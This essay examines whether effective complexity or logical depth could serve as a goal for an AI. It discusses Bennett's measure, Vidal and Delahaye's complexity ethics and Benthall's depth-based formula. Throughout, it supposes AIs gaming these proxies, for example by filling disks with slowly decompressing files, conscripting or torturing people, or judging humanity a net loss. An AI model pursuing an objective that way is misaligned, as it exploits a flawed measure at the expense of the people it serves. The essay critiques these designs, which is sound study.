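### Separating regularities from accidents

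The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd define the effective complexity of a thing as the length of "a highly compressed description of its regularities". Suppose someone tosses a coin 500,000 times and writes each result twice, producing a string of a million digits. A program that outputs the string has to contain all 500,000 results, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is a little over 500,000 bits. Its only regularity is that the digits come in equal pairs, so its effective complexity might be only a few dozen bits.

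Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turn this idea into an exact definition. They treat each possible explanation of a string x as a model M, which gives a probability to every string. K(M) is the length of the shortest program that computes the model, and H(M) is its entropy, the randomness it leaves unexplained. Then

effective complexity of x = smallest K(M) among models where x is typical and K(M) + H(M) ≤ K(x) + Δ

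"Typical" means that the model doesn't make x much less likely than its usual outcomes. Δ is a tolerance that someone has to choose. For the string of pairs, three models are worth comparing:

| Model | K(M) | H(M) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly this string | About 500,000 bits | 0 | About 500,000 bits |
| Any string of equal pairs | A few dozen bits | 500,000 bits | About 500,000 bits |
| Any string of a million digits | Slightly less | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |

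If Δ is small, the first two models qualify. The second is much shorter, so its length is the effective complexity. If Δ were above about 500,000 bits, the third model would qualify too, and the pairs would count as a coincidence. Ay and colleagues show that every string becomes simple if Δ is large enough. They also prove that random strings have low effective complexity, roughly 20 bits plus some overhead for a million coin flips.

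### Who decides what is regular

The philosopher James McAllister objected in 2003 that the effective complexity of real data depends on what the investigator wants to know. In a temperature record, for example, one scientist may look for the daily cycle and treat everything else as noise, while another looks for a slow warming trend. *Effective Complexity* (2020), a reply to McAllister, summarises his argument as saying that data have no unique set of relevant regularities, and therefore no unique effective complexity.

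The definition by Ay and colleagues gives a single answer only after someone has chosen a programming language, the tolerances and, in many uses, a set of constraints. They describe a scientist who thinks it important that the fine-structure constant, a basic number in physics, is about 1/137. This scientist accepts only theories that explain the value, and so tends to find the universe more complex than other scientists who regard the value as an accident.

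Gell-Mann accepted part of this. In the discussion printed with Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe*, he said that for shorter messages one has to know the language and the level of detail before defining absolute quantities, "if at all". The physicist Wojciech Zurek was more hopeful, and suggested that observers who communicate easily will also agree on which ways of grouping details are simple. They may, but they could still disagree about which details matter. For example, a priest and a property developer can easily describe a churchyard to each other but want to keep different parts of it.

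### Logical depth and four strings

Charles Bennett's logical depth does not require anyone to separate regularities from accidents. It measures how much computation an object's history plausibly contained. Imagine a computer that runs programs typed at random by a monkey. Let P(x) be the probability that it outputs x and then halts, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

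P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^−b

With b at 10, this means that fast programs account for less than 1/1,024 of the probability of getting x. The table compares four strings, each a million digits long:

| String | Shortest program | Effective complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Very short | Low | Shallow |
| Coin flips | About a million bits | Low | Shallow |
| Digits of π | Very short | Low | Possibly deep |
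| Answers to hard logic puzzles | Short, if a simple rule lists the puzzles | Low | Deep, if no shortcut exists |

A short loop prints the zeros, and a program that contains the coin flips can print them straight away, so both strings are quick to produce. The digits of π take more work. Bennett called them only possibly deep because nobody had ruled out a short program that produces them faster. The puzzle example comes from Sebastian Benthall's *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* (2014). Each puzzle asks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. A short program can find the answers by trying every combination, but this may take a very long time.

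Ay and colleagues found that if a string's effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold, computing the string from a near-shortest description must take an astronomically long time. Below the threshold, the string may be logically deep or shallow. So anything that an AI could compute from such a description in a practical amount of time stays below the threshold, unless someone adds constraints that raise its score. An AI that pursued effective complexity would therefore depend heavily on those constraints, which are judgements about what is important.

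Depth has an advantage over compression progress, because the device that encrypts zeros and then reveals the key would earn no reward. Anyone with the key can produce the encrypted string quickly, so the string is shallow. Bennett also proved that a quick process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one (the "slow growth law"). An AI would therefore have to run a long computation or find an object that is already deep.

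But the computation that makes a string deep can be pointless. To prove that deep strings exist, Bennett describes a program that simulates every computation up to an enormous number of steps and prints the first string that those computations hardly ever produce. The string is deep by construction and has no other interesting property. Running the program would take far more time and memory than any physical computer could provide, but a smaller useless calculation could still produce a fairly deep string.

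### A universal ethics of complexity

In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose that organised complexity, measured by logical depth, is valuable in itself. They want principles that a robot or an extraterrestrial could also apply, and they point out that an ethics concerned only with humans gives no basis for judging whether it would be wrong to destroy a newly discovered planet full of life. Depth suits their purpose because its definition is mathematical and doesn't refer to people. It also applies to many things people already protect, such as endangered species, old buildings, novels and scientific theories, all of which took a long time to develop and would be hard to replace.

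They derive three duties from this:

- Preserve organised complexity. Destroying one of a hundred copies of a book matters less than destroying the last one.
- Augment it, for example by proving a theorem or composing a symphony.
- Promote whatever preserves and augments it. Recording the symphony counts, as does founding a library for recordings or helping a government that funds libraries.

The second duty requires a rule for distributing complexity. Suppose a government can leave two towns with depths of 5 and 5, or of 9 and 2. Vidal and Delahaye list five possible goals, which disagree about this case:

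| What to maximise | Score for 5 and 5 | Score for 9 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of both towns taken as one object | Depends on what they share | Depends on what they share |
| Sum | 10 | 11 |
| Lowest depth | 5 | 2 |
| Highest depth | 5 | 9 |
| Product | 25 | 18 |

They don't choose between these goals, and reply that a theory based on happiness has the same problem. The reply is fair, but it leaves a political decision to whoever programs the AI. The scores also depend on where someone draws the boundaries. Bennett shows how to combine a deep string with coin flips so that the flips and the result are each shallow. Anyone who has both can quickly recover the deep string. If a museum keeps the two shallow strings in separate buildings, the total depth, added up building by building, is close to zero. Moving them into one building creates a deep collection.

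#### Geniuses, murderers and contented people

Vidal and Delahaye admit that a strict reading of their theory would make a genius worth more than an average person. They recommend equal rights anyway, because this seems most compatible with democracy and therefore with an efficient society. They argue that a murderer is as complex as anyone else but has destroyed one complex being and threatens others, so society should look for a way to protect both itself and the murderer's life. They would prefer a dictatorship to a democracy if it preserved and created more complexity, but they think democracies do this better.

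Most people would accept each of these conclusions, but each depends on an empirical claim. If unequal rights produced more science and art, the theory would favour unequal rights.

Vidal and Delahaye likewise value happiness because it helps people survive, reproduce and build things. A gardener might live contentedly for eighty years and leave nothing behind. Under their theory, the gardener's life would deserve protection because every human being is logically deep, but the contentment would have no value of its own. Other things being equal, an equally long but miserable life would rank higher if it produced a symphony.

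Depth alone cannot easily explain even why killing is wrong. When asked how complex dead bacteria are, Bennett answered that they are probably still "pretty deep" immediately after death and become shallow only as they decay. By the same reasoning, an embalmed body could stay deep for centuries. A defender can appeal to the second duty, since a dead person creates nothing new. But that would give much weaker protection to people who are unlikely to create anything more, such as patients in the last weeks of a terminal illness.

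#### Harmful complexity

A virus that causes a deadly disease is also the product of a long evolution. In *Complex-Information Ethics Theory* (*Journal of Big History*), Solis (2022) thinks complex systems have value in themselves, but asks people to perpetuate and enhance only what is "net positive". Some complex systems are not worth keeping because of their effects on the complexity around them. Under this rule, people could wipe out a virus that kills hosts far more complex than itself. They might also keep a frozen sample, which would preserve most of the virus's logical depth at little risk.

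The rule is sensible, but someone has to calculate the net effect. Humans have driven many species extinct, so an AI that counted only complexity might judge us, like the virus, to be a net loss. Solis also asks whether to save a rare plant if that means giving up farmland, and remarks that it is hard to be an environmentalist when your children are hungry. Most parents would choose another field of wheat, even though it adds almost no information and the plant may carry information that exists nowhere else.

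### Is depth a value or a cost?

Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, argues that depth measures how hard an object is to produce. The last California condor would be much harder to replace than one cow among a billion, but someone who needs a meal or a jacket would rather have the cow. Szabo compares valuing things because they are hard to produce to Karl Marx's labour theory of value. He agrees that deep objects are often valuable, because a part that evolved or was designed for one purpose tends to be useful for others. Depth is therefore evidence of value, but with plenty of exceptions.

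A defender could reply that depth does not count wasted effort. An old rock may have taken a billion years to reach its present state, but Bennett would call it shallow if a computer could reproduce the process quickly. Depth counts only work that nobody could have skipped. This answers the charge that slow workers would create more value than fast ones, but not Szabo's main point, because unavoidable work can still produce something useless. (Marx's theory also counted only the labour that society needed to make a product.)

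Bennett's own example supports Szabo. Bennett found the pull-tab of a beer can outside his hotel and called it a trivial and worthless byproduct of evolution. Yet he judged that it had probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation that brewed the beer, because such a tab could hardly exist without life, humans and industry. When someone asked how the tab compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he replied that the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much".

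His answer about the whole civilisation depended on which type of computer is the standard. If it does one thing at a time, a civilisation can be much deeper than a tab. If it can simulate many processes at once, simulating anything else that a beer-drinking civilisation would normally produce adds no time. An engineer who chose the parallel machine would therefore give an AI that had already saved the tab much less reason to protect the Alhambra.

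Vidal and Delahaye cite the blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin payments, as something with great logical depth and intrinsic value. Computers extend this record by making huge numbers of guesses until one meets an arbitrary condition. An AI with a duty to increase logical depth could cover a country with such computers, even if no one used Bitcoin any more.

### Benthall's objective for an AI

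Benthall wanted a formula that would stop an all-powerful AI from ending human history. He treated this as a separate and easier problem than creating a good world. Let u be a description of the universe at some future time, h a description of humanity up to now, and D(u) the logical depth of u. D(u/h) is the depth of u for a computer that receives h for free. Benthall first proposed that the AI should maximise

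f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u)

This favours futures that don't build on what humanity has done, the opposite of what he hoped. Suppose human history has a depth of 40, and the AI can choose between two futures with a depth of 100. One continues human history, so knowing h saves 40 units of work. The other replaces everything human with an unrelated calculation, so knowing h saves nothing.

| | Continues human history | Replaces it |
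|---|---|---|
| D(u) | 100 | 100 |
| D(u/h) | 60 | 100 |
| First formula: D(u/h) / D(u) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Second formula: (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Third formula: D(u) − D(u/h) | 40 | 0 |

During the discussion, Benthall noticed a problem and tried the second formula, which has the same fault. He then suggested the third, which he called "like the opposite" of his original proposal, and defended it in a follow-up post. Of the three, only the third gives a higher score to the future with people in it.

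The third formula's score can't go much above 40, because by Benthall's own rough rule, knowing h can never save more work than h contains. An AI could reach that score just by storing a complete record of human history, since the record has a depth of 40 and anyone who already has h can produce it almost at once. This record would score as well as a civilisation that flourished for another million years.

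A commenter on the follow-up described a similar result, in which the AI scrambles the description of humanity with a long calculation and fills the universe with the output. Knowing h would still save work, but nothing recognisably human would remain. Benthall replied that a simple version of this would not give the universe enough depth, which doesn't help much if extra depth can't raise the score.

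#### People as parts of a computer

Commenters had already asked why a deep future should contain people living ordinary lives. One suggested that the AI might overwrite human brains with a program for solving logic puzzles, or keep the brains and use their neurons to store the results of long calculations. The commenter also imagined people enslaved as parts of a giant computer, each following simple rules, much as someone might train chimpanzees to do.

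Benthall answered that using humans in such a computer would have no advantage, since other parts would do the same job. He contrasted it with a world in which everyone makes art about the human condition, where human history is essential to the result. He then wondered whether his formula captured the difference. The commenter thought it didn't, and saw no reason why the happy artists should differ predictably in depth from the enslaved workers.

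Another commenter asked whether the formula would score a future higher if someone in it did not stub a toe. Benthall replied that he was trying to preserve human existence, and that humanity survives stubbed toes all the time. The commenter found this worrying, because an objective that can't rank two such similar outcomes is unlikely to rank every future a powerful AI could create. Pain might even raise the score if it made people think frantically, which would give the AI a reason to torture them.

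#### Writing humanity into the formula

With the term h, Benthall's objective is no longer neutral in content. He included it so that the AI would not treat human history as just one source of computation among many. In the follow-up he suggested that h could cover human DNA, the structure of the brain, culture and technology. He wanted h to include everything that might matter, so that it would contain people's values even if nobody could say where.

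This is a clever way to avoid listing human values, but the formula does not distinguish those values from everything else in the description of humanity. The description would include torture manuals as well as hospitals, and the AI could build on either. It would also contain more about people who left extensive records than about those who passed on their history by word of mouth. One critic argued that the proposal depended almost entirely on h, and that anyone able to write h could simply tell the AI to keep humanity in existence.

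Benthall also acknowledged that his first formula might make an AI needlessly hostile to extraterrestrial life, because the formula was meant to discourage computation that doesn't start from human history. Vidal and Delahaye developed their ethics partly to include such life. If adding h works, it makes the objective safer for humans by giving up the impartiality that attracted Vidal and Delahaye to depth.

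### Complex worlds and complex values

The complexity-of-value thesis, as Arbital defines it, is about how much information an AI's goal must contain. An AI that creates a complex world doesn't necessarily satisfy it, because a simple goal can have very complicated results. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it has produced orchids, tapeworms and the human brain. "Maximise logical depth" is likewise a short goal, even if an AI pursuing it would build something that no human could understand.

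An AI that pursued complexity could produce intricate results that nobody cares about. The forum post *complexity based moral values* suggests that human morality may rest on an intuitive sense of complexity, which would explain why people respect someone who spends a lifetime breaking difficult codes. One commenter replied that a randomly chosen thing of a given complexity would look like an extremely complicated scrambling function, not like the ability to recognise images. People admire complexity mostly when it does something, means something or belongs to somebody's life. A designer who wanted an AI to value complexity in the same way would have to add those conditions to its goal.

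### No trained agents

No one seems to have trained an agent to maximise effective complexity or logical depth, so the evidence about such agents consists of definitions, theorems and thought experiments. One obstacle is that no program can calculate either quantity for every object. *Complexity Measures* (1999, since updated), an online notebook, criticises most measures of this kind as impossible to compute for anything people would care about.

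Vidal and Delahaye hope that approximations will be good enough, as they have been for Kolmogorov complexity. An approximation used for research only has to work on the objects researchers study, whereas an AI would search for objects that the approximation overrates. If the approximation estimated depth by decompression time, for instance, the AI could score highly by filling disks with files that decompress slowly.

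Bennett also points out that things look more random and less deep than they are until someone understands them. An AI relying on its own estimates would therefore undervalue whatever it did not yet understand. It might clear a forest because the ecology looked random, and discover the mistake only afterwards.

In *Local Compositional Complexity*, Mahon (2025) proposes a narrower, computable measure of whether data has the kind of structure that could carry a message. Speech, writing, drawings and photographs are complex in this sense, while uniform or random data is not. The measure might help in the search for signals from other civilisations. As a goal for an AI, it would favour producing more messages, and a libellous message could score as highly as a benign one.
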